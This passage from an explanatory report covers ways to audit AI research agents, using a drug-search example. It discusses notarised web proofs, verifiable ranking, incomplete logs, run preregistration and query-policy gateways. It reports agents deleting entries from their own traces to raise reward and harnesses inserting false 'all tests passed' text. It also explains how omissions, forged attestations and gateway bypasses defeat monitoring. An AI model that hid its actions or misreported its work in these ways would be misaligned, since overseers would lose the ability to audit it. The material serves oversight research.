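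1. The operator's software opens a TLS connection to the journal, and the notary helps to set it up. Each of them ends up with only part of the key. They use multi-party computation, a technique for calculating a result together without revealing the inputs to each other.
2. The operator and the notary jointly encrypt the request. The journal's server sees what looks like an ordinary visit from the operator's address.
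3. The server responds, and only the operator can read the text. Without sole control of the key, the operator could not have composed a valid response of its own.
4. The notary signs a commitment to the messages exchanged.
5. The operator shows the auditor the relevant parts of the exchange and hides secrets such as passwords.
6. The auditor checks the notary's signature, confirms that the revealed text matches the commitment, and checks that the server's certificate belongs to the journal's domain.

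The auditor also needs to know which notary to accept and how to compare a web response with the agent's record. VET puts this information in an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's model and tools and how to verify each one, including the notary's public key. The document also identifies, by hash, the code that turns a tool call into a web request and extracts the result from the response. An auditor who ran this code on the notarised response for call 5 would get 70 and reject the recorded 60. VET can also notarise calls to the model, so the auditor can check that the model received the text the journal sent.

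### How far to trust the notary

A notary that colludes with the operator can invent the whole session. An auditor who is online at the time can avoid this risk by acting as the notary. Most auditors arrive later, though, and have to trust whoever did act as the notary, so a notary run by the operator gives them no assurance.

TLSNotary suggests requiring signatures from several independent notaries, so that an operator would have to corrupt most of them. But each notary has to witness its own session, so the agent would have to repeat the search for each one, and a live search engine might return different results each time. Grigor and colleagues also tested running a notary inside protected hardware, which increased the total time for a 32-round session by about 12%.

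Two weaknesses remain even with an honest notary. Old proofs stay valid, so the operator could present last year's version of a page as today's. To prevent this, Grigor and colleagues suggest adding a cryptographic timestamp or a fresh public random number. The operator also chooses what to reveal, so it could show the sentence with the stroke counts and hide the one saying that every patient had already had a stroke. An auditor should therefore ask for the whole article and allow the operator to hide only passwords and similar secrets.

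### What notarisation costs

Grigor and colleagues report that notarised calls typically take less than three times as long as direct ones. They measured calls to language models from a cloud server with a very fast connection, using 500-byte requests and responses of about 1 kilobyte. A direct call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.80 seconds and a notarised one took 2.46 seconds. Across five models, the first notarised call was roughly 15–80% slower than a direct call.

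The slowdown grew in longer conversations because each call to a model resends the whole conversation, which gives the notary more data to process. By the 32nd round, the slowdown ranged from 1.9 to 7.9 times and exceeded three times for four of the five models. A search query does not include the conversation, so the first-call figures are a better guide for searches. Page size may be a bigger problem. The public notary in these tests accepted at most 16 kilobytes of downloaded data per session, less than many web pages contain, and the researchers' own notaries accepted up to 64.

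Notarisation is slower over ordinary internet connections. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) simulated several kinds, with a 1-kilobyte request and a 2-kilobyte response. Notarisation took 3.6 seconds over fibre and 14.5 seconds over cable, mainly because the operator must upload about 30 megabytes of preparatory data. If the eight Velorin calls ran one after another, they would take about half a minute over fibre and two minutes over cable. That is tolerable for a medical question, but the delay would be much longer for an agent that makes hundreds of calls.

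TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster method. The notary connects to the website itself and passes encrypted messages between the site and the operator. It records the traffic but cannot read it. Afterwards, the operator supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the text revealed to the auditor is what the encrypted traffic contained, without revealing the private data used to prove it. This took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds on the same simulated connections. Someone who could redirect the notary's connection to a fake server could deceive it. Some websites also block visits from data centres, where notaries often run. For public pages such as the journal article, the faster method is probably good enough.

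TLSNotary's software also supports only TLS 1.2, so it cannot notarise a site that accepts only the newer TLS 1.3. In its 2026 roadmap, PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group behind the project, lists work on TLS 1.3 as paused and plans a production-ready release for the second half of the year.

### Fetching pages through protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is protected hardware that can prove which program it is running by producing an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program. A proxy program inside such hardware can fetch a page and attest to the request and the response. *πCreds* (2026) traces this design to an earlier system, Town Crier, and notes that both hardware proxies and their cryptographic alternatives work with unmodified websites. Several of the cryptographic alternatives are in production.

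In Grigor and colleagues' tests, calls through a hardware proxy took only about 1–20% longer than direct calls. But the proxy handles everything in readable form, so a flaw in the hardware could expose passwords and private queries as well as allow false attestations.

Their trading agent, VeriTrade, combines the two methods. It gets prices from CoinGecko and betting odds from Polymarket through a hardware proxy, because these data are public. It then asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to trade and notarises that call, which carries a secret access key and may include a private prompt. An authenticated decision took 5.80 seconds on average, compared with 4.20 seconds when the model call also went through the hardware proxy. The researchers considered the extra delay acceptable for an agent that trades only periodically. An agent investigating Velorin could likewise use a proxy for public pages and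 a notary for a medical database that requires a login.

Hardware proxies are weakest when the operator has physical access to the machine. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that researchers compromised encrypted data by attaching a device to a server's memory bus, using equipment that cost under $1,000. AMD plans no mitigation, because its design does not cover physical attacks. On Intel servers, the researchers extracted the keys that sign attestations. An operator with such a key could forge an attestation for a page that no proxy fetched. An auditor should therefore insist that someone other than the operator house the proxy.

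### Proving that a ranking followed the published procedure

A web proof of call 1 would show that the search engine returned those ten links in that order, with the manufacturer's site first, but not why. The provider of a search service might rank documents lower because a sponsor dislikes them, skip part of the search to save money, or answer from an old copy of its collection. In *V3DB*, Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026) designed a database whose provider can prove that it did none of these things in a particular search.

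V3DB searches by meaning. An embedding model converts the query and each document into vectors, lists of perhaps several hundred numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The database returns the top-k list, which contains the k documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Comparing the query with every document would make the proof far too large, so V3DB uses an approximate method that examines only part of the collection.

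Before accepting queries, the provider sorts the vectors into groups around central points. It splits each vector's offset from its group's centre into blocks and replaces each block with the number of the most similar entry in a codebook of typical blocks. In most tests, this reduced a vector to eight numbers. The provider pads the groups to equal size and publishes a commitment to this snapshot, made from a Merkle root and a hash of the codebooks. A search then has five steps.

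1. Measure the distance from the query to the centre of every group.
2. Select a fixed number of the closest groups.
3. For each selected group, split the query's offset from the centre into blocks, and make a table of the distance from each block to every codebook entry.
4. Estimate the distance to each document in those groups by looking up its code numbers in the table and adding the results. Give the padding a distance so large that it can never win.
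5. Return the k documents with the smallest estimated distances.

Normally the provider sends only the list. If a client challenges it, the provider generates a zero-knowledge proof that these steps, applied to the committed snapshot, produce exactly that list. The proof reveals neither the vectors nor the index, which matters to companies that sell access to patents or legal records. The proof would also expose an agent's operator who altered the list, because it verifies only for the original.

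Sorting is expensive inside such a proof. V3DB therefore lets the provider sort the distances beforehand, and the proof checks the result. It has to establish that the sorted list y contains the same entries as the original list x, which it does with a random number α:

(α − x₁)(α − x₂)…(α − x_L) = (α − y₁)(α − y₂)…(α − y_L)

If the lists contain the same L entries, the two sides are equal for every α. If the provider has dropped or replaced an entry, they are equal for at most L of the enormous number of possible values of α, so a random choice almost certainly exposes the change. The proof then checks that the first k distances are in order and that no later distance is smaller than the k-th.

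### What a ranking proof costs

Qiu and colleagues compared V3DB with a baseline that does the sorting and table lookups inside the proof. They used a server with 256 processor cores and 1 tebibyte of memory.

| Collection | Design | Proving time | Peak memory | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 slots | Baseline | 2.85 s | 12.5 GiB | 7.4 ms |
| 8,192 slots | V3DB | 0.79 s | 11.1 GiB | 7.6 ms |
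| 65,536 slots | Baseline | 527 s | 747 GiB | 12.9 ms |
| 65,536 slots | V3DB | 24.2 s | 447 GiB | 10.8 ms |

V3DB's headline gains of about 22 times in speed and 40% in memory come from the larger collection. On the smaller one, it was 3.6 times faster and used about 12% less memory. An auditor can check a proof in milliseconds on either collection, but generating one for the larger collection takes 447 GiB of memory even with the improved design, which is feasible for an occasional dispute but impractical for every query.

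Proving time depends on the search settings as well as the size of the collection. For a million vectors, it ranged from 5.8 to 29.2 seconds when each vector had 128 numbers, and from 12.2 to 264 seconds when each had 960. The fastest of these proofs took less time than the one for 65,536 slots because the search examined fewer groups and used shorter vectors.

Settings that make proofs faster also miss more documents. On the 960-number vectors, an accurate configuration included the true nearest neighbour in the top 100 for 52% of queries and took 264 seconds per proof. A configuration chosen for faster proofs took 13.4 seconds, but included the nearest neighbour for only 42% of queries. A list can therefore omit the closest document and still have a valid proof, because the proof covers the approximate search procedure, not the ideal ranking.

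### What a valid ranking proof leaves open

The proof starts from the query's vector and does not cover how the provider obtained it. A provider could convert "Velorin side effects" into the vector for "Velorin benefits" and still produce a valid proof of the search. If the embedding model is public, an auditor can recompute the vector from the recorded query. Otherwise the provider would need a second proof that covers the embedding model, and such proofs are slow. Grigor and colleagues report about 15 seconds for a neural network with only 61,000 parameters, roughly a million times smaller than a modern language model.

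The document vectors raise the same problem. The commitment fixes whatever the provider put in the snapshot, so before committing, a provider could give an unwelcome report a misleading vector or leave the report out. The proof also doesn't show that the snapshot is current. Qiu and colleagues leave that to signed bulletins or public logs, where an auditor could look up which commitment was in force on the day of the search.

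V3DB also cannot force a provider to answer a query or to produce a proof when challenged, although a contract could treat refusal as a failed audit. It does not check whether the documents are true either, so the procedure ranks a false report planted in the collection like any other.

### Repeating the search

An auditor without a notary or a cooperative provider can rerun the recorded queries and compare the results. A match is fairly good evidence that the record is genuine, but a mismatch proves little on the live web, because publishers edit and delete pages and search engines update their indexes and ranking methods. Results can also depend on the user's location, language and search history. An auditor in Paris who repeated call 1 a month later might get ten different links even if the operator had recorded the call honestly.

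Archived copies can help an auditor check individual pages. If a web archive captured the journal article near the date of call 5, the auditor could look up whether it gave 60 strokes or 70. The recorder could also have an archive save each page as the agent reads it, which would provide independent evidence with little extra work. However, the archive fetches the page separately, so it may receive a different version, and it often cannot reach pages behind a login. An archived page also doesn't show where a search engine ranked it.

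Researchers who compare agents have the same difficulty with live search, and many now use fixed collections. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) adapted the BrowseComp benchmark to use a fixed, curated set of documents instead of live search services, because changes in those services made results hard to reproduce and compare. *CORE* (2026) still used BrowseComp-Plus in November 2026, with 830 questions and about 100,000 web documents. *DRBench Pro* (2026) disabled the models' built-in web search for its controlled tests and had them search and open pages in a single copy of English Wikipedia, labelled 1 July 2026.

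An auditor can exactly repeat a search of a fixed collection only if the record contains everything the search engine used. In the *CORE* experiments, the software added the agent's reasoning, when available, to the query before converting it into a vector. An auditor who had only the query would compute a different vector and might get different passages. Agent Flight Recorder deliberately leaves the model's reasoning out of its records, so they might not be enough to repeat such a search.

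The auditor also has to obtain the same documents the agent used. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) froze 1,062 research papers as a snapshot identified by a hash, with full text for 656 of them. Its public release contains a list of the papers and a script for rebuilding the collection, but not the papers themselves. If an author has since revised a paper, the rebuilt collection may no longer match the hash. The auditor would know that something had changed, but would need the original copy to see what the agent had read.

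## How can an auditor tell that no search was left out?

If the recorder never wrote down a ninth Velorin call, the hashes of the other eight would not change, the chain would still verify, and the root would still match the checkpoint. An auditor can therefore use these checks to detect changes to recorded calls, but not to detect a call that was never recorded.

Records can be missing from a log even when the operator is honest. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, notes that ordinary logging software loses records by itself. The paper also cites an earlier study in which agents deleted entries from their own traces, sometimes unprompted, when that raised their reward.

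### Two histories with the same log

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that an operator's own log can never be enough to support a claim about everything an agent did. To be auditable, such a claim has to specify four things before anyone reads the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the necessary records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Suppose a hospital commissions the Velorin search and forbids queries that contain a patient's name. The operator claims that every query in the run complied. The audit can end in one of three verdicts:

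- **Supported:** evidence shows that the records capture every query, and each query complies.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one authentic query broke the rule.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

The proof starts from four premises.

1. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out an action, but it never records one that did not happen.
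2. An independent writer, such as a gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it.
3. The audited party cannot alter or forge the independent writer's records.
4. A sound decision rule returns "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false.

Two different histories could produce the same log. In one, the agent made only the eight calls in the log, and none contained a patient's name. In the other, it also made a ninth call that did contain a name, and the operator left that call out of the log. A rule based only on the log must return the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

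A corollary in Zhao states that no sound rule can ever return "supported" if a violating action could always have happened without changing the independent records. A second corollary applies this to signed logs. Signatures, hash chains and even outside checkpoints of the operator's entries cannot reveal an omission, because a query left out of the log changes none of them.

One authentic query with a patient's name contradicts the operator's claim, however many other records are missing, but supporting the claim requires records that cover every query. A claim is harder to contradict when the violation is that something didn't happen. In Zhao's main example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email, and the mail gateway shows one with no approval on the authorization server. This contradicts the claim only if the server's log is complete, since the approval might have been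 in a lost entry.

The asymmetry reverses when the operator claims that a search took place, for example that the agent sent at least one challenge query. A single authentic entry supports this claim, and only a complete record could refute it. The premise that nobody invents records is doubtful here, because an operator might fabricate a challenge query to satisfy a rule, though it has little reason to fabricate a violation. The auditor would therefore want a notarised response or an entry in the search provider's own log.

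### A test with 28 false records

Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain failed to expose false records. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran aider, an open-source coding assistant, on fourteen programming tasks. Its harness, the program that calls the model and carries out its tool calls, also writes the record of each run. The researchers added a hash chain to that record, then changed the harness to write false records during the runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model never produced, claiming that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had hashed exactly what it wrote.

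The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness that recorded every request to the model and every reply, along with the processes that started and the files that changed. One check looked for items in the ledger but not in the harness's record, and found the 14 missing replies. A reverse check looked for items in the record but not in the ledger, and found the 14 invented paragraphs. Neither check flagged any of 28 unaltered aider records.

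This test was easy because the researchers knew what was false, and it concerned missing model replies rather than missing searches. In a harder test, they fixed the rules for comparing the two accounts before running 84 new sessions with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses. They then altered one item in each of 66 records, and the checks found 64 of the changes. They later added two more harnesses, which brought the total to 116 of 122 changes found, and the reverse check raised no false alarms on 140 unaltered records.

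Careful reading did not reliably detect altered records. In a test on 115 pairs, each an original and an altered copy, the AI reader that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Groups of three human annotators, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

The ledger also exposed omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding tool, left 37 of the model's 412 tool calls out of its saved records. SWE-agent accepts one call at a time, so when the model sent several together, it refused the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the refusal. Of the 37 missing calls, 35 were refused either for this reason or because the tool rejected an argument. The refused calls never ran, so no results are missing, but an auditor couldn't tell from the saved records what the agent had tried to do.

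The ledger's record of model traffic can't reveal that a harness altered a search result before passing it to the model, because the false text appears in both accounts being compared. Dai and colleagues created a similar case by changing the output of failing tests. They caught the change in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to change, because the ledger had separately logged the exit code with which each test process reported failure. A web page has no equivalent code, so the auditor would need evidence from the source, as with the stroke counts in call 5.

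Someone also has to check that the ledger is accurate. For the 84 GPT-5.5 sessions, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls, which matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned only 426 of 584 calls, so even an independent record may be incomplete.

### Ways to expose a missing call

Designers have proposed several remedies. Each depends on something that the auditor must check or take on trust.

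| Remedy | What it adds | What the auditor has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| A single gateway | One point that sees every call | The agent has no other route to the network |
| Recording before execution | No call runs without a record | The operator cannot switch off the rule or erase the latest entries |
| Sequence numbers | A missing entry leaves a gap | Someone other than the operator numbers every call |
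| An attested gateway | Proof of which program the gateway ran | The hardware is sound and all calls went through it |
| Reconciliation with the source | A second list of the same calls | The source keeps a full log and the auditor knows every account |

For the GPT-5.5 sessions, Dai and colleagues ran each harness in a network namespace, an isolated network environment within the operating system, whose only exit was the logging proxy. No connection bypassing the proxy succeeded in any of the 84 sessions. An operator could still open a second exit, so the auditor should inspect the configuration or have someone other than the operator host the agent.

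In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a tool runs only after the gateway has saved a record of the action. If the gateway can't reach the evidence store, it refuses the action. The gateway's checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in total in 99% of cases, excluding network and model time. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a similar design. Both delays are negligible compared with the time a web search takes, but the agent stops if the evidence store goes down.

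The resulting trail, which Muruaga describes as complete, is complete only for actions that pass through the gateway, and only if nobody compromises the gateway or the store. A company worried about a hijacked agent can reasonably assume that neither has been compromised, but an auditor who distrusts the company has much less reason to assume this, because the company usually runs both the gateway and the store.

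Sequence numbers can reveal entries that someone later withholds. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing witnesses, which are programs that the agents cannot influence, at five points: where an agent calls a model, calls a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. The witnesses keep their signing keys in protected hardware, and each one numbers the entries on its channel consecutively. If the operator hands over entries 5 and 7 but not 6, the auditor knows that entry 6 exists. A live system can raise an alarm as soon as entry 7 arrives without entry 6. If the last entry is withheld, there is no later entry to reveal the gap, so the witness should also sign a final count of the entries.

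A call that takes an unwitnessed route gets no sequence number, so it leaves no gap in the numbering. Sardianos and colleagues therefore require the deployer to publish a sealed list, before the system starts, of the channels that have witnesses and the known channels that don't. An investigator can then distinguish missing evidence from evidence the deployer never promised to collect. Their design, HANSARD, has not yet been built. Theodoro simulated the problem of unnumbered calls by letting 5% of actions bypass the gateway. The 95% intervals estimated from the sequence numbers contained the true number of actions in only 0.2% of trials.

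The recorder from Bindschaedler and colleagues cannot detect an event missing within an epoch. For future work, they suggest running the gateway in a trusted execution environment. An auditor could then check that the gateway ran the published program instead of trusting the operator to leave recording switched on. This attestation would not cover the surrounding network, so the auditor would still need evidence that the agent could not bypass the gateway.

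An auditor can compare the operator's log with the search provider's own log. A query that appears only in the provider's log points to an omission, and one that appears only in the operator's log points to a fabrication. But a mismatch may not be conclusive, as Zhao shows. In one of the paper's constructed examples, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, while the mail gateway's log lists four from the same account. It is unclear whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person could have used the account. Giving each audited agent its own search account would remove most of that doubt.

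Reconciliation fails if the operator uses an account that the auditor doesn't know about, or a search engine that needs no login. It also requires providers to share their logs. If a provider won't, its invoice may help. For example, if the operator logged 800 queries but was billed for 900, the auditor can ask about the other 100.

### Estimating what every log missed

When records go missing by accident, an auditor with two incomplete logs can estimate how many calls neither contains. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose log A contains 80 calls, log B contains 60, and 48 appear in both. Log B therefore has 60% of the calls in A. If it also has 60% of all calls, the total is:

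80 × 60 / 48 = 100

The two logs together contain 92 different calls, so about eight are in neither.

Theodoro tested this method by replaying recorded agent sessions while killing and restarting the software that forwards the logs. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of the 277 runs kept for the main analysis. However, the method relied on a record of the end state, such as changed data and sent messages. With only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. A search usually changes nothing, so a search agent would leave little end-state evidence for this method to use.

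The method is also unsuitable for detecting concealment. It assumes that the calls missing from one log are not a special group, but an operator who hides unwelcome searches removes calls selectively. Theodoro simulated selective loss by making losses a fifth higher for operations that the end-state record could not show. The interval then contained the true number in 19% of trials, but it was barely wider than before, so its width did not reveal the error.

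### Information that never reaches the gateway

Even a perfect log of retrieval omits what the model learned in training. An agent could answer the Velorin question from memory and then search for a page to cite. The log would record the search correctly, but it would not show that the agent already had its answer before searching.

Cached results cause a similar problem. If the agent saved a report on Velorin last week and reads it from memory today, no request crosses the network. The recorder should treat the read as a tool call and link it to the original search. A person can also paste a search result into the conversation, which puts the text in the prompt without the agent retrieving it.

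Other tools may reach the web without looking like search tools. A code interpreter can download pages, and some model providers run web searches on their own servers as part of a single model call. In that case, the call to the model passes through the operator's gateway but the queries do not. Theodoro gave an agent a tool that could run a script of many operations at once, and the agent took 86% of its 1,283 actions through it. A second model took 97% of its actions that way. The logs had one entry per script, whatever the script contained. To record each search a script makes, the operator has to route the script's network traffic through the gateway and log each request separately.

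### Ten complete logs and one published answer

An operator can record every call and still mislead the reader by running the agent ten times and publishing the answer it likes best. The published run may have a complete log, valid signatures and matching records from every source. If each run has a 20% chance of giving the favourable answer, the chance that at least one of ten does so is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

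Repeated runs give different results. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) lists every autonomous run on its scheduling problems, including failures. On one problem, nine sessions with Claude Sonnet 5 produced results between 535,930 and 554,332, a spread of about 3%. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) distinguishes choosing the best output, which a few attempts can do well, from ranking agents, which takes tens of runs. Trying several times is acceptable in itself, but a reader who sees only the best run cannot tell how an ordinary run would have turned out.

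A partial remedy is to register runs before they start. The operator would write down the question, model version, tools, query policy, number of runs and method for choosing the final answer. An outside party would timestamp a commitment to this plan and issue a number for each run. For every number, the operator would then have to report an answer, a failure or a reason for stopping.

Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study, publishing their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data. Trial registries also let people find studies whose results were never reported. The Velorin agent could find the unreported trial in call 6 only because someone had registered it.

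Theodoro's own study shows how registration helps. The plan called for 300 runs in the main condition, but 23 failed integrity checks. Without them, the method succeeded in 269 of 277 runs and met the registered criterion. If all 23 count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, and the criterion is no longer clearly met. A later analysis restored the 20 excluded runs that had full records and found 288 successes in 300. Readers can weigh these versions because the planned number of runs was public. If the paper had reported only the 277 runs, readers would not have known that any were missing.

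Registration is a weaker safeguard for AI agents than for drug trials because an operator can easily rehearse in secret. A drug trial involves many patients and doctors and may take years, while an operator can run an agent ten times in an afternoon and then register the eleventh attempt. Honest registrations disclose such history. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which tests changes to a coding agent, one registration states that the researchers had used the same task set before and names the earlier results they had looked at while repairing the new version.

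To detect rehearsals, an auditor could ask the model provider how many sessions the operator's account ran, though this again depends on knowing every account. Alternatively, the auditor could withhold the question until the operator has registered the agent and its settings. *Conformal Kelly* (2026) applies the same idea to data. An AI agent tried about 200 configurations of a forecasting method, and the final test used a sealed period that the agent could not see. The published results file has only 47 rows, because most trials were informal sweeps within larger experiments. The paper discloses the larger number, but a reader with only the file would have underestimated the number of configurations tried by a factor of about four.

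### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but it doesn't require anyone to show that the logs are complete. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use.

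These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to products under the safety laws in Annex I. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their designs change significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change. A general research assistant that answers a question about Velorin would probably not count as high-risk, but one built into a medical device might.

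Zhao argues that the logging required by Article 12 is not enough to settle a claim about an agent. The article doesn't specify which records would decide a particular claim or who should write them, and it doesn't mention a second record to compare them with. An operator could satisfy it with a log that only the operator controls. Technical standards may add detail. When Zhao checked in September 2026, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval.

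The article sets more specific logging requirements for remote biometric identification, which includes systems that search for a face in a database. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, and who verified the results. They must also record the input data, but only where "the search has led to a match". A log could therefore meet the minimum while omitting the input to every search that found no match.

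## How are rules about queries enforced, and what do fixed query templates achieve?

A complete log of the Velorin search would show that the agent never looked for evidence against the drug, but by then readers would already have the answer. A gateway can act sooner. To decide what to let through, it needs a query policy, which is a set of machine-checked rules about the queries an agent may send and the queries it must send. Such a policy is a function of two inputs:

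P(c, h) = allow, refuse or not yet

Here c is the call the agent proposes, and h is the history of its calls and their responses so far. "Refuse" means the call will stay unacceptable whatever the agent does next. "Not yet" means it will become acceptable once the agent has done something else. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, uses a similar function, but its middle verdict means that a person must decide.

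The gateway can block a query that breaks a rule before the call runs. It can also treat the agent's answer as another proposed call and withhold it from the reader until the agent has made the required searches.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the limits of such checkpoints. It shows that monitors that watch a program step by step, and stop it when it is about to break a policy, can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens. Whether a run breaks the rule depends on that run alone. Every breach shows up after a finite number of steps, and no later step can repair it.

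"No answer before a challenge query" is a rule of this kind. A run breaks it by sending an answer with no challenge query in the history, and the gateway can block that step. "The agent must send a challenge query at some point" is not such a rule, because an agent that hasn't sent one might still do so. Schneider makes the same distinction with the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller can stop. An agent can stop too, so a release rule guarantees only that no answer appears without a challenge query first. A gateway that can add steps could also send the challenge query itself.

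"The search was fair" is not a safety property either, because it depends on what other queries would have returned. If the agent searches for "Velorin benefits stroke", a neutral query might have returned the same ten links, or it might have returned two critical reports. The agent didn't send a neutral query, so the history is the same either way, and the gateway, like the auditor in Zhao's proof, can't tell whether the word "benefits" tilted the evidence. Schneider's example is information flow. Whether a program leaks a secret in one run depends partly on what it would have done in other possible runs, which a monitor doesn't observe.

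Fairness also depends on what queries and documents mean. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) sorts policies into four classes, and a monitor that reads only the record of calls can't check the fourth.

| Class of policy | Example for the Velorin search | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Action-local | Search only the approved databases | The proposed call |
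| Relational | Open only pages that an earlier query returned | The call and earlier data |
| Timed | Don't answer from a registry search over 30 days old | The call, earlier data and a clock |
| Content-semantic | Make a serious attempt to find contrary evidence | The meaning of the text |

Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule, which excludes every leak but also some harmless runs. It is hard to see what rule about queries could similarly exclude every unfair search, so a query policy can only make some kinds of slant harder to introduce.

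Even a checkable rule depends on how its author defines the events. In Schneider's example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message. A rule about searches must likewise cover the pages that a code interpreter downloads.

### A policy for the Velorin search

A query template is an approved query form with blanks that each accept only certain values. A short policy for the Velorin question could use three templates.

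| Template | Query | Sent to |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | [drug] AND [outcome] AND trial | Medical database |
| Challenge | [drug] AND [outcome] AND ("no effect" OR "not significant" OR withdrawn) | Medical database |
| Registry | [drug] | Trial registry |

The drug blank accepts "Velorin" or its chemical name, and the outcome blank accepts "stroke", "death" or "bleeding". Four more rules complete the policy:

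- **Results:** each query returns up to 50 records.
- **Pages:** the agent may open a page only if an earlier query returned it.
- **Budget:** the agent may send ten queries. The gateway refuses any query that would leave too few for the templates the agent has still to use.
- **Release:** the answer waits until each template has run at least once without an error.

Suppose the agent starts with "Velorin benefits stroke", which was call 2 in the original search. No template produces that text, so the gateway rejects the call, logs the rejection and returns the list of available templates. The agent then proposes the trials template with "Velorin" and "stroke". Both values are on the lists, and the call would leave nine queries for the two remaining templates. The gateway allows the call, builds the text "Velorin AND stroke AND trial" itself and sends it to the database.

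After a registry search, the agent submits its answer that Velorin cuts the risk of stroke by 25%. The policy returns "not yet" because the challenge template hasn't run. Once it has run, the policy allows the same answer through. The policy doesn't check the content of the answer, so it doesn't detect that every patient in the trial had already had a stroke. It also doesn't require the agent to follow up the finished trial that has no results.

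The release rule blocks the answer for as long as the medical database is down. The policy therefore needs a fallback, such as a reply that identifies the missing search and gives no conclusion.

### Checking calls before they run

The best measurements of this kind of enforcement come from customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, tested a checker on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. The checker uses Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. For each proposed tool call, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the conversation, such as the time of a booking, and Z3 checks whether they are consistent with the policy's constraints.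 If they are, the call runs. Otherwise the software blocks it, reports the conflicting constraints to the agent and allows up to three new attempts.

With the checker, 29% of the agent's write calls, the ones that change data, were invalid, down from about half without it. The agent also made fewer correct write calls, but it completed slightly more tasks overall. It was also more consistent. The rate at which it succeeded on every attempt at a task fell by 26% as the number of attempts rose from one to four, compared with 40% without the checker.

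Translating the airline's 1,242-word policy into logic was difficult. When a language model wrote the constraints directly, the code often didn't run. Letting the model repair its errors produced code that ran but left out many essential rules. A commercial tool from Amazon covered about 95% of the policy, by a language model's estimate, but it mistranslated the cancellation rule, allowing cancellations within 24 hours of booking without prohibiting them afterwards. The solver blocks a call only when constraints conflict, so a missing prohibition lets the call through. The researchers had to review and repair the final version by hand. The checker also depends on the model that extracts the facts, since a wrong booking time can lead Z3 to a wrong decision even when its reasoning is valid.

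Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, reverse the default. Their gateway allows a call only under these conditions:

allow ⇔ at least one permit applies, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no check ends in an error

The gateway rejects any call that no permit covers or that depends on missing data. It takes its facts from the company's database and its own history, so an agent can't get a refund approved by claiming that the customer agreed. The rules can also refer to earlier events, for example by requiring that the agent has read an order before changing it. The researchers wrote the policies in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that the gateway's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules.

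Five Qwen models attempted τ²-bench tasks with and without the gateway. The agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the gateway and none with it. The gateway's effect on task completion depended on how much information the agent received when a call was refused. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the gateway, 68.9% when a refusal stated only that the call hadn't run, and 70.9% when it also included the broken rule and a hint. The difference between 70.9% and 72.7% is not statistically significant. Agents that received only a bare refusal often sent the same call again. One model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 distinct actions.

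The proof doesn't cover whether the rules express what the airline or shop wanted. Sankar and colleagues formalised only the parts of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. They used a language model to draft the rules and corrected them by hand. The gateway also can't stop harm in the text of a reply. In a separate test with malicious instructions, attacks of that kind succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes with the gateway, compared with 41.0% without it.

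These results probably apply only partly to searches. Blocking a refund protects money, but an agent whose query is blocked will look for another wording. The comparison between refusals with and without an explanation seems more applicable to searches, because an agent that knows which template its query failed to match can use that template.

### Holding back the answer

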